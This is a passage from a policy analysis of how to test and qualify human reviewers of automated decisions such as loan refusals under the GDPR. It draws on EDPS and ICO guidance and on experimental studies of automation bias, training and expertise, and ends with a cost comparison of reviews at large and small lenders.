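A bank that tests reviewers with planted cases must stop each one before it reaches a credit agency or changes anyone's record. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, calls for regular "red team" anomalies only where they will not affect individuals or harm the reviewers' performance. The institution should record how accurately and quickly reviewers respond.

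Planted errors are useful because the software's real errors are too rare to measure a reviewer's performance well. The checklist gives, as an example, re-examining 10% of an institution's decision logs. In the example above, 10% of the refusals would be 100 files, with about five errors among them.

Even a test with 20 planted errors gives only a rough estimate of how well a reviewer detects errors. Suppose she catches 14 of the 20, or 70%. By Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, the 95% interval for her true detection rate runs from about 48% to 85%, so she may be missing anywhere from one in seven errors to about half. If the law set a pass mark of 14 out of 20, a reviewer who catches 70% of errors on average would fail about 39% of the time, and one who catches only half would pass about 6% of the time.

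With 140 of 200 planted errors caught, the interval narrows to between 63% and 76%. One person would take a long time to meet 200 planted errors if the bank kept them rare enough to be realistic, but ten reviewers could meet 20 each. The pooled result suits a legal duty that falls on the bank, since the authority wants to know whether the bank's review process works. It could also hide one reviewer who catches almost nothing. A small test can identify that person, because someone who catches 3 of 20 has a true rate between about 5% and 36%, but an employer should not use such tests to rank the other reviewers.

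### Second reviews, time and later corrections

In a blind second review, another person decides the same case without knowing the first reviewer's answer. The EDPS contrasts this parallel arrangement with a sequential one, in which the second person confirms or challenges the first decision and may be influenced by it. The software's score can influence both reviewers. Baum and Laux point out that, of two people in the same position, one may form a judgement independently of the system and the other through it. If both officers see a score of 310 before they open the file, their agreement is weaker evidence that the refusal was right. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* addresses this by having reviewers record a judgement before they see the machine's recommendation.

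Two blind reviews of the same cases also give a rough estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 30 wrong refusals and the other finds 28, with 21 on both lists. The second reviewer found 21 of the first one's 30, or 70%. If her 28 are also about 70% of all the errors, the total is about 40. The reviewers found 37 different errors between them, so they missed about three. This calculation assumes that one reviewer's chance of finding an error doesn't depend on whether the other found it. In practice, both reviewers tend to miss the difficult errors, so the number missed is probably higher.

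Time per case is easy to record and can show that a proper review was impossible, as in the Spanish agency's example of 21 pages a minute. Above the minimum time a proper review needs, it is a poor measure of quality. In one of the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new screen design helped participants find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The recorded time can also include periods when the reviewer has a file open but isn't working on it.

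Controllers can count the decisions that a court, an ombudsman or a senior colleague later overturns. This count captures mistakes in real cases, but it depends on who complains. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a better method for research at AI companies, which is to follow randomly selected outputs, record what kind of human review each received, and report how many defects emerge, how serious they are and how long they take to find. A bank could similarly re-examine a random sample of the loan refusals that its reviewers confirmed. It could not simply wait for the errors to emerge, as it can when approved borrowers default, because an applicant who was refused never gets the chance to show that he would have repaid the loan.

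### Four conditions for effective oversight

A test score does not explain why a reviewer does badly. The most useful list of possible reasons comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a joint work by computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and psychologists. They start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and argue that a person does it effectively if and only if four conditions hold:

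- **Causal power.** The person can change the system's behaviour or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives no such power, and neither does a workplace that ignores objections.
- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to choose an action that reduces it.
- **Self-control.** The person can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone who has not slept lacks self-control in this sense, and so does someone whose job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
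- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to other people's interests. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

On their account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. So a loan officer who cannot overturn a refusal is not morally responsible for letting it stand, even if her name is on the file.

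Sterz and colleagues deliberately left competence off their list of conditions for an effective reviewer, because a competent person knows what to do and is able to do it, and the other conditions already cover both. They still expect competence to make a reviewer more likely to meet those conditions, and they doubt that anyone could be effective without it.

| Condition | What a qualification could secure | What a performance test could reveal |
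|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Nothing, since the employer grants it | Whether an override changes the outcome |
| Epistemic access | General knowledge of lending and of the system, but not facts missing from the file | Whether the reviewer recognises planted errors |
| Self-control | Very little | Whether detection falls late in a shift or in a long queue |
| Fitting intentions | Very little, beyond excluding people with a record of misconduct | Whether the reviewer treats matched applicants alike, if the test includes them |

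A qualification could therefore secure part of one condition. Sterz and colleagues, however, think training could in principle help with all four, for example by teaching people to notice when their attention is slipping. They expect subject expertise to help mainly with knowledge, and sometimes with causal power. But a rule requiring a course cannot guarantee these benefits. Good intentions are especially hard to secure by any method. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that satisfying work may encourage them, but also says that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from doing the job badly.

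In Polish employment offices, several conditions failed together. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to override it, but according to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A course would have dealt with one of these problems. A test in a quiet training room might have missed most of them, because an adviser could spot an error there and still leave it uncorrected at her desk. A performance test has to take place during the reviewer's ordinary work to cover all four conditions.

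### The Supervisor's paper and current guidance

Most of the EDPS's September 2025 paper is about organisations' mistaken assumptions that a system will hand over the cases it cannot manage, that its operators will know when to step in, and that a person and a machine together will do better than either alone. The paper gives an example of each assumption failing. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, for instance, staff formally had to check automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but performance targets rewarded the number of notices, and many employees processed them without a proper review.

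The paper defines human oversight as "meaningful" when active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions, and as "effective" when it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. Reviewer A's oversight would meet neither definition, however hard he or she worked. The definitions demand considerably more than the "authority and competence" of the 2017 guidelines, which someone could have without ever correcting a mistake. But the EDPS expressly offers no legal interpretation, so a bank's lawyer could fairly reply that the definitions do not change Article 22.

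The EDPS also sees an urgent need for standard ways to measure how well human oversight works. Sterz and colleagues report that critics of human oversight, notably Ben Green, similarly demand evidence that people can oversee a system before the law relies on them to do it.

None of this supports abandoning credentials. The EDPS thinks effective oversight in fields such as radiology and finance may require expertise in those fields. Its 2026 checklist, which it says is not a formal compliance tool, includes a list of the skills each role requires alongside detection rates, override rates and periodic tests of how people decide without the system's help.

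The ICO puts more weight on reviewers' credentials than on testing them. Its audit toolkit, *Human review*, lists appropriate qualifications and adequate training among the ways to meet the ICO's expectations. It includes "mystery shopping", in which the controller gives reviewers deliberately misleading information, only as an option to consider. The ICO does expect a documented test plan with sample sizes and target accuracy rates, but mainly for the software's outputs.

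One reason for this caution is that the tests are difficult to design. Langer and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on compliance with the AI Act, describe methods ranging from checklists to experiments. An auditor can quickly use a checklist to confirm that someone has warned the reviewer about automation bias. An experiment would measure whether staff who oversee the system for a set period detect its errors and override them correctly. Running one takes people trained in psychology or a similar discipline, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. It is also unclear whether the controller should repeat the experiment after every software update or change of staff.

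As a compromise, they suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment if the answers are unclear. This would save money, but it would miss the controllers that most need testing. A bank with complete training files would give clear answers even if its reviewers approved everything, so it would not be tested. An authority would do better to choose controllers for testing at random or by the number of people their decisions affect.

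### Decisions without an agreed right answer

Testing reviewers with planted errors only works when a decision has a right answer, and many decisions about people do not. Reasonable loan officers can disagree about whether to lend to a self-employed builder who had a good year but faces an uncertain one. Fairness is even harder to test because, as Langer and colleagues note, its definitions cannot all be satisfied at once. A test based on one definition would mark down reviewers who sensibly applied another.

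Supporters of testing can reply that many errors are clear-cut, such as arrears that belong to someone else, an income figure that is two years old, or an applicant's letter that nobody read. Where the right decision is a matter of opinion, a controller can test consistency instead of correctness. It can give a reviewer two applications that differ only in the applicant's name or neighbourhood, or compare her decisions with those of a panel that worked blind. The EDPS recommends giving reviewers criteria for a good decision where no objective answer exists, and the panel could use the same criteria.

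The reply works for clerical mistakes and some kinds of discrimination, but not for judgements such as the builder's prospects. Reviewers will concentrate on whatever the test rewards. An officer who finds 19 of 20 mistaken identities may still be very bad at judging those prospects, and the test won't measure this. For such decisions, evidence that the reviewer has studied or practised lending may be the best a regulator can get.

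### Reviewers who recognise the test

Planted cases may also look odd. If the fictional applicants never have a phone number, reviewers will soon notice and tell their colleagues. Their scores will then rise while real applicants are no better off. Controllers can make planted cases harder to spot by adapting real closed files, varying the type of error and planting only a few at a time. They can also compare the results with a blind second review of real cases. If a team catches 90% of planted errors but a second reviewer keeps finding real errors the team missed, the planted cases are probably too easy or too obvious.

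Reviewers can know that some cases are planted, as airport screeners do, without harming the test. The EDPS observes that attention declines when errors are rare, and the chance of a test gives people a reason to keep looking. The test then measures how well reviewers perform while errors are being planted, so a bank that tested for a month and stopped could not assume that its detection rate would last.

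*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes research on oversight more broadly because much of it consists of controlled studies in which people check outputs in artificial tasks, with measures that only stand in for real oversight. Planting errors in a live queue reduces this problem, since the reviewer has her usual workload, screen and manager. But the errors are still artificial, and a bank that designs its own test can choose easy ones. An outside body would have to supply the cases, or at least inspect them, before an authority could put much trust in the score.

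### Testing as surveillance of staff

A controller that measures detection rates and time per file is monitoring its employees, and the records are personal data about them. The pressure of being monitored may also make their reviews worse. Sterz and colleagues expect accountability to make some people more attentive and others more stressed. They give the example of a reviewer who must file a report after every override and who may leave a bad output alone if she doubts that she can justify changing it. A planted-error programme could instead encourage reviewers to override sound decisions for fear of missing a planted error, which is another reason to count wrong overrides as well as missed errors.

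Employers can reduce these harms by telling staff about the tests in advance, reporting most results for the whole team and using them to find faults in the process. The EDPS checklist recommends analysing the causes of a failure instead of looking for someone to blame. It also proposes a maximum workload per shift and rest periods for people who make high-stakes or distressing decisions. If the whole team's detection rate drops sharply after 3 p.m., the bank should change the caseload before it disciplines anyone.

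But an employer cannot promise that test results will never affect an individual. If a loan officer catches 3 of 20 planted errors, and still does badly after help and a lighter caseload, the bank has to take her off reviews. Otherwise it would be relying on someone it knows is bad at catching errors to protect applicants.

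## Whether training and expertise make reviewers better at catching errors

When a bank takes a loan officer off reviews because she keeps missing planted errors, its managers must decide what to look for in her replacement and what to teach the officers who remain. A legislature that wants to set qualifications has to make the same choice. It could require any of four kinds of competence:

| Kind of competence | What it means for a loan officer | Closest existing rule |
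|---|---|---|
| Subject expertise | Years of work in lending, or a qualification in it | The American rules that reserve certain refusals for clinicians |
| Knowledge of the particular system | Knowing, for example, that this bank's score handles irregular income badly | California's privacy regulations and Canada's directive |
| General AI training | A course on what AI does well and badly, including automation bias | The AI Act's duty to promote AI literacy, which the Omnibus weakened |
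| Practice at spotting errors | Working through files in which her trainers know the score is wrong | No binding rule, though the EDPS recommends planted errors |

An employer can combine these, but most experiments test only one or two of them, and the results differ.

### Subject expertise

Most of the evidence on subject expertise comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, along with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were all correct in the first ten cases, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports how often the radiologists chose the correct rating:

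| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than the others, although they still gave the wrong rating more often than the right one. Moderate experience made little difference, which is a problem for a law that would have to set a minimum number of years. All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was correct, so an employer who had only seen them work with accurate software could hardly have told who would do better when it was wrong.

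Two smaller studies also suggest that reviewers with more training are less easily misled by AI. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and by 4.3% among qualified radiographers. The radiographers also trusted the AI less, which protects them from bad advice but may make them keep a mistaken first impression. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a far larger effect in simulated breast-imaging cases, where the odds of automation bias at the higher of two training levels were about one-eleventh of those at the lower. The direction of this effect is plausible, but the study cannot establish its size because only 20 trainee doctors took part. They also read written descriptions instead of actual images.

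Inexperienced doctors also tend to gain the most from correct advice, according to earlier research discussed in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*. But in the paper's own study of collapsed lungs, even emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases when they had AI assistance, and the paper concludes that experience is not a "sufficient safeguard". Expertise therefore reduces the harm from a bad recommendation, but experts who ignored the software would still make many mistakes.

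Outside medicine, the advantage of expertise looks smaller. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public in decisions about tutoring. When the AI showed only a label and the label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and the members of the public 75.5%. The tutors also relied less than the public on wrong advice when the software highlighted the relevant passages, but the groups did not differ significantly when it gave only written reasons. A well-written explanation may persuade experts as easily as anyone else, which is a concern if a bank's software begins to justify its refusals this way.

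### Professionals in lending and hiring

The most relevant experiment for data protection law comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. About 44% had more than five years' experience, and 55% often used decision-support software.

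The researchers began with 528 members of the public, who acted as applicants. Each solved as many sums as possible in five minutes. Each also received a loan of 100 experimental units, worth €4.30, which a pretend investment turned into 300, and decided how much to repay. The researchers then trained AI models to predict the results from personal characteristics. A "generic" model, which included gender and nationality among these characteristics, favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

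The professionals saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Some had advice from the generic AI, some had advice from the fair AI and some had none. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), compares the average results of their choices with what they would have earned by following the AI:

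| | No AI | Generic AI: people's choices | Generic AI: its recommendations | Fair AI: people's choices | Fair AI: its recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking: units repaid per 100 lent | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Hiring: sums solved | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than chance, and AI advice did not improve their results. They followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

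This reluctance did not prevent discrimination. Participants without AI slightly favoured women on average. The generic AI turned this into a bias against women and also made participants less likely to choose Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias, but German participants who used it remained biased against Italians. Reviewers can reject many of a system's recommendations and still reproduce its biases or replace them with their own. A regulator who saw how often these professionals departed from the AI's advice might well have concluded that they were exercising genuine oversight.

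The experiment shows that a relevant job title and several years' service do not guarantee that someone will recognise or correct a discriminatory recommendation. It does not show that lending experience is useless, because it had no comparison group of lay people, and bankers have no particular reason to be good at guessing whether a stranger will return a few euros in a game.

### Knowledge of the particular system

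The same experiment also tested whether telling reviewers about a system's faults helps. The researchers warned participants with the generic AI that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The researchers also showed these participants a table of the characteristics the AI preferred. The participants still followed it as readily as those who had the fair AI, and afterwards rated it as equally fair.

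However, Gaudeul and colleagues paid participants for choosing applicants who performed well, and the generic AI's advice was worth more than the fair AI's. A participant who understood the warning might still have followed the generic AI's advice for the money. The result is therefore good evidence that information alone won't make reviewers want to correct a known fault, but weak evidence about reviewers who already want to. A bank's loan officers may have similar incentives if their bonuses depend on repayment.

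A more specific kind of teaching has produced better results. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, examined whether people can learn the types of question that a large language model tends to get wrong. They used two measures to decide whether a pattern of errors is worth teaching:

- coverage = the model's errors that fit the pattern ÷ all its errors;
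- error ratio = the wrong answers that fit the pattern ÷ the right answers that fit it.

Suppose a bank's software refuses 1,000 loans, 50 of them wrongly, and 60 of the refusals concern self-employed applicants. If 20 of those 60 are wrong, the pattern "self-employed" has a coverage of 40% (20 of the 50 wrong refusals) and an error ratio of 0.5 (20 wrong refusals to 40 correct ones). Stringham and colleagues treated 0.5 as the minimum worth teaching. An officer who learned this pattern could concentrate on those 60 files and might find up to 20 of the errors, but the pattern would not help her find the other 30.

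In a user study, 20 people judged whether they should rely on GPT-3.5 for various questions, before and after a lesson on the model's strengths and weaknesses. After the lesson, 18 of them were better at predicting its failures. The average improvement was large, at 0.88 standard deviations.

The lesson also misled people in some subjects. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because participants applied descriptions that did not fit. A loan officer who learns that the score handles irregular income badly might start to distrust it for every applicant with two jobs. The participants were doctoral students and their friends. They answered the same questions twice, and no control group did so without the lesson, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

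Predicting an error is also easier than correcting it. Stringham and colleagues set out to explain an earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues, which found that such lessons made people more accurate when they worked with image-recognition software, but not when they answered exam questions with a language model. Someone may know that the model is bad at statistics and be worse at it herself. In lending, this suggests that knowledge of the system works best when combined with subject expertise, because an officer who knows which refusals to doubt still has to judge whether the applicant can repay.

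Training on a particular system also goes out of date. On one set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five patterns worth teaching for GPT-3.5, which covered 37.6% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, they found only one, which covered 11.2%. If credit software changes in the same way, a new version will have fewer weaknesses that a trainer can describe, and its remaining errors will be more scattered. A law that requires reviewers to know the system would also have to require retraining after any major update, because an officer trained on last year's version could doubt the wrong files.

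### General AI training

A general course on AI is the easiest training for employers to buy, because the same course suits a bank, a hospital and a welfare office. The best test of whether such a course keeps people from following wrong AI advice is a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically.

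The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the patients. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors, about 70% of participants consulted the recommendations. Assessors who did not know which group each doctor was in then scored the quality of the doctors' reasoning.

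Doctors given unchanged recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The errors probably lowered scores by more than this in the cases that contained them, because the average includes three cases without errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the gap in the other three would be about 28 points. Doctors given the planted errors also made the correct diagnosis their first choice less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

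The trial shows that bad advice can still mislead doctors who have a medical degree and 20 hours of AI training. Qazi and colleagues had no untrained group, so the trial cannot show that the training was useless. Untrained doctors might have lost 14 points, or 30. But a regulator should not accept a certificate of such training as proof that a reviewer will catch errors.

Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, measured performance before and after training. They recruited 60 people with little experience of chatbots. Participants ranked items in imaginary survival situations, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version. Halfway through, everyone watched a video on AI literacy and on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. One group then learned general rules for writing prompts, while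 the other learned to leave their own assumptions out of the prompt and to ask the model for criticism and evidence.

After the special training, GPT-4o became less likely to repeat a participant's wrong items in the same position, with odds about a quarter of what they would otherwise have been. But neither group's final rankings were more accurate after training than before. The accuracy of a participant's first ranking, made alone, predicted both the quality of the AI's advice and the accuracy of the final ranking. The sample was small and the task was very different from any official decision, but the finding matters for reviewers who use a chatbot as an assistant. If a loan officer misreads a bank statement and asks the chatbot to check her reasoning, the chatbot may repeat her mistake. Knowledge of lending would do more to prevent this than a lesson on prompts.

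Data from everyday use look more encouraging. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) grouped users by how skilfully they worked with AI and measured the share of the AI's failures that were "invisible", with no sign in the conversation that anything had gone wrong. The share was 85.6% among the least fluent users and 22.1% among the most fluent, who challenged the AI more often and refined its answers, but also had more failures in total. Users were not randomly assigned to become fluent, so the difference may reflect habits they already had. Still, it is a reason to think that long use of AI could teach people something that a short course does not.

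### Practice at spotting errors

Psychologists who study automation distinguish two kinds of error that people make when they rely on it too much. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the machine did not raise an alarm. For example, a loan officer might not notice that an application the software approved without a warning used a stolen identity. If she instead confirms the software's mistaken refusal of a loan, she makes a commission error, which means following a wrong recommendation.

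*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether experiencing a system's failures during training makes people better at catching them. Its 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, one group experienced cases in which the system missed a fault, while the other was only told that failures might occur. The first group relied less on the alarms and missed fewer of the faults that the system failed to flag, but they followed wrong diagnoses as often as the second group.

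Comparing practice with a warning alone is useful because a warning is the easiest way to make reviewers aware of automation bias, as the AI Act expects. Practice worked better, but only for the type of failure that participants had practised on. People who learn that an alarm can fail to sound do not seem to conclude that a diagnosis can be false. If this holds for loans, an officer's training should include wrong refusals, perhaps of several kinds. With only 24 participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on commission errors.

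One bad experience with a machine can have a lasting influence on the person using it. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a diagnostic aid before it failed, and whether this was their first or second failure. Failures affected people's behaviour more strongly than periods of reliable operation did. A few cases that the system gets wrong, shown early in an officer's training, could therefore have a disproportionate influence.

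In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects beginners and experts alike, that it occurs in teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The radiologists' results since then show that experience can reduce the bias considerably without preventing it. For a refused applicant, a reviewer who catches 45% of errors is much better than one who catches 20%.

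*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases in which the system is known to be wrong, giving them clear authority to override it, and ensuring that they face no career penalty for doing so. This is sensible advice, but Bahner and colleagues' results suggest that an employer should check whether the training helped reviewers catch wrong recommendations as well as missing alarms.

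### Whether design and workload matter more

Changing what reviewers see may help where training has not. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI diagnosed six fictional patients. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw a figure for ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light that showed how far to trust the advice. The rating averaged the verdicts of three language models from different families.

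The doctors with this extra information scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups had AI training, so the trial shows that a design change can raise scores beyond what that training achieves. It does not show that design matters more than training, because no group received extra training instead of the extra information.

The traffic light also gave doctors new evidence about each case, in effect a second opinion. A bank could copy the method by having independent models check each refusal and flag those on which they disagree. The colour would rate the advice, unlike the red, amber and green labels in the ICO's case study, which rated candidates and led recruiters to neglect the red ones. But officers might neglect the green cases in the same way, and models trained on similar data can make the same mistake.

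Other design changes have helped less. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested several ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. This means they rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice, which gives a d′ (a measure of how well they told the two apart, where 0 is chance) of about 0.3. Richer screens changed how often people followed the AI, but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. Participants were right in at most about 64% of trials, and would have been right in 75% if they had always followed the AI.

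Those figures are a reason to avoid training that only makes reviewers more suspicious. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that measures against automation bias can lead people to give a system's output too little weight, and that the people affected by the decisions may bear some of the resulting harm. A loan officer who overturns a correct refusal may leave the borrower with a debt he can't repay. Training should make her better at telling correct refusals from incorrect ones.

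An alternative is to stop showing reviewers the machine's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared two forms of help on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. Showing people the model's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right, but produced no significant gain where it was wrong. Dividing each question into smaller tasks, which people completed without seeing the model's answer, avoided this imbalance. However, on the questions the AI had answered correctly, people scored 25.1 points lower with the smaller tasks than with the two leading answers.

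In a loan review, the officer might answer specific questions, such as whether the arrears belong to this applicant and whether the income figure is current, before seeing the score. She would be less likely to adopt a wrong score but would also benefit less from a correct one, so this order suits decisions in which a wrong refusal does much more harm than a wrong approval.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, an older paper, provides the basis for the case for lighter workloads. It found that people fail to monitor automation when several tasks compete for their attention, that this happens to experts too, and that simple practice does not overcome it. If so, a trained officer with 300 files a day may do no better than an untrained one, and money spent on training would achieve more if it were spent on reducing each officer's caseload. This is a reasonable inference, but none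 of the trials described here compared extra training with a lighter caseload. A legislature therefore has no experimental evidence to justify regulating only one of them, and it has good reason to regulate both.

### Finding the good reviewers

Averages also hide large differences between individuals. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang reported in 2023 that most judges who overrode a risk score made worse decisions than they would have by following it, while a minority made better ones. All of them held the same office, so a defendant could not tell from the office which kind of judge he had. Similarly, Dratsch and colleagues' participants were all radiologists, so a rule requiring only that reviewers be radiologists would have accepted every one of them, including those who got four out of five misleading cases wrong.

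In *AI Knows Best?*, the tutors' average rate of over-reliance on wrong labels was 9.5 points lower than the public's, but scores within each group had a standard deviation of 21 or 22 points. As a rough estimate, if the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen tutor would do better than a randomly chosen member of the public about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if background made no difference. A professional background therefore helps an employer who hires 100 reviewers, because their average will be better, but it is a weak guide to whether the person who reviews a particular application is any good.

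Reviewers' self-assessments do not reliably show how well they use automated advice. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, how much participants said they had relied on the AI was not significantly related to how often they had followed it. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found a similar gap among clinicians, who were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. They felt slightly more confident with the software's help, but their confidence did not depend on whether the software was right, so choosing reviewers for their confidence would do little to improve accuracy.

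Employers could test candidates for susceptibility to bias before appointing them, which Laux and Ruschemeier list among the common remedies within a deployer's control. But valid tests are hard to find. Laux and Ruschemeier note that psychologists still dispute how well the Implicit Association Test, a widely used measure of unconscious social bias, predicts what people do. No standard test for automation bias exists yet. A sample of the actual work with planted errors would be a more direct test.

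Credentials can still be useful as a minimum requirement. A law could require reviewers to know the subject and the current version of the system, which would exclude people who have almost no chance of finding an error. It could then require the employer to check the reviewers' results. The judges' results also suggest that if only a minority of reviewers improve on the system's decisions, the employer should send them the hardest cases or have one of them confirm other reviewers' overrides. The other reviewers should keep the power to change decisions, because without it they would not provide the human intervention that Article 22(3) of the GDPR requires.

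### From experiments to loans, jobs and benefits

The experiments contain far more errors than most real queues. The AI was wrong in 12 of 40 mammograms, in 25% of the trials in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, and in half of the cases given to Qazi and colleagues' treatment group, compared with 5% of refusals in the loan example. People who see frequent errors have more chances to become suspicious, so real reviewers may be less alert than these participants. But missing a wrong diagnosis in a fictional patient harms nobody, so doctors may look harder when the patient is real.

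Real reviewers can also find out things that the software does not know. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had six facts about each applicant and could not ask for more. A loan officer can phone the applicant about the arrears, and her experience may be most valuable here. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes how front-desk staff, risk analysts and outside agencies work with automated models to assess borrowers, and argues that human judgement is indispensable in lending. It did not test this by experiment, but it gives reason to suspect that laboratory tasks understate what a good loan officer can contribute. Such tasks also understate the problem of coordinating staff, because one employee may speak to the applicant while another, who has never met him, decides.

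But experience may teach less in lending than in radiology. A radiologist can often learn from a biopsy whether she was right. A loan officer never learns whether an applicant she refused would have repaid, and a recruiter never sees how a rejected candidate would have done the job. Participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment complained in interviews afterwards that they had received no feedback on their own decisions or the AI's. An officer who confirms refusals for ten years could become more confident without becoming more accurate. A rule that counts years of service would be easier to justify if employers also had to show reviewers the results of second reviews and successful complaints.

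The professionals interviewed generally put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. There were only 13 of them, so this can't be taken as typical. But training also won't help an applicant much if the reviewer recognises the error and believes her employer would rather she left it alone.

Expertise is probably more useful for reviewing benefits decisions than loan decisions. Whether a family qualifies for a payment often depends on written rules and documents, so there is more often a right answer, and an official who knows the rules can check a result by working it out again. Appeal tribunals also show officials where they went wrong. None of the trials described here tested this with benefits officials, so a legislature that wanted to set qualifications for them would have to rely on evidence from other kinds of decisions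 or fund a trial first.

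## What a requirement would cost, and who would pay

A competence requirement for reviewers would make employers pay for courses and for the hours that staff spend on them. Employers might also have to pay qualified reviewers more, and hire more of them if each case took longer. Qualified reviewers may be hard to find. Some EU governments have told the European Commission that skills in supervising AI are scarce and that private employers compete for them. If a welfare office couldn't hire enough reviewers, families would wait longer for their benefits.

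Small organisations would pay more per case. A large bank can spread the cost of training one reviewer over thousands of loan refusals, while a small lender that refuses 20 people a year may pay just as much for the course. If some small lenders gave up automated scoring, or stopped lending, their customers would have fewer places to apply. Organisations could instead spend the training money on a more accurate scoring system or on lighter caseloads for reviewers.

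### The cost of one review

The cost of a review has two main parts, the reviewer's time and a share of the training:

cost per case = (hourly wage × hours spent) + (annual training cost ÷ cases per year)

Suppose, to keep the sums easy, that a reviewer costs £30 an hour to employ and £1,000 a year to train. A two-minute review then costs £1 in staff time, and a 15-minute review costs £7.50. Training adds 50p per case for a reviewer who handles 2,000 cases a year, and £50 per case for one who handles 20.

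| Assumed time per case | Large bank (2,000 cases per officer) | Small lender (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes, no training | £1.00 | £1.00 |
| 2 minutes, with training | £1.50 | £51.00 |
| 15 minutes, no training | £7.50 | £7.50 |
| 15 minutes, with training | £8.00 | £57.50 |

If the bank's officer spends 15 minutes on each file instead of two, the bank pays £13,000 more a year, which is 13 times the cost of training. At the small lender, the same change costs £130 a year, which is less than the cost of training. With 15-minute reviews, review time and training cost the same at about 133 cases a year.

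The bank therefore has little reason to complain about the training. Its main expense is the time officers spend on reviews, and much of that expense comes from the present law, because a bank that wants to stay outside Article 22 of the GDPR already has to give its officers long enough to make a genuine decision. The small lender has a much stronger objection to a training rule, since nearly all of its extra cost would be new.

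### What licensing does to wages and quality

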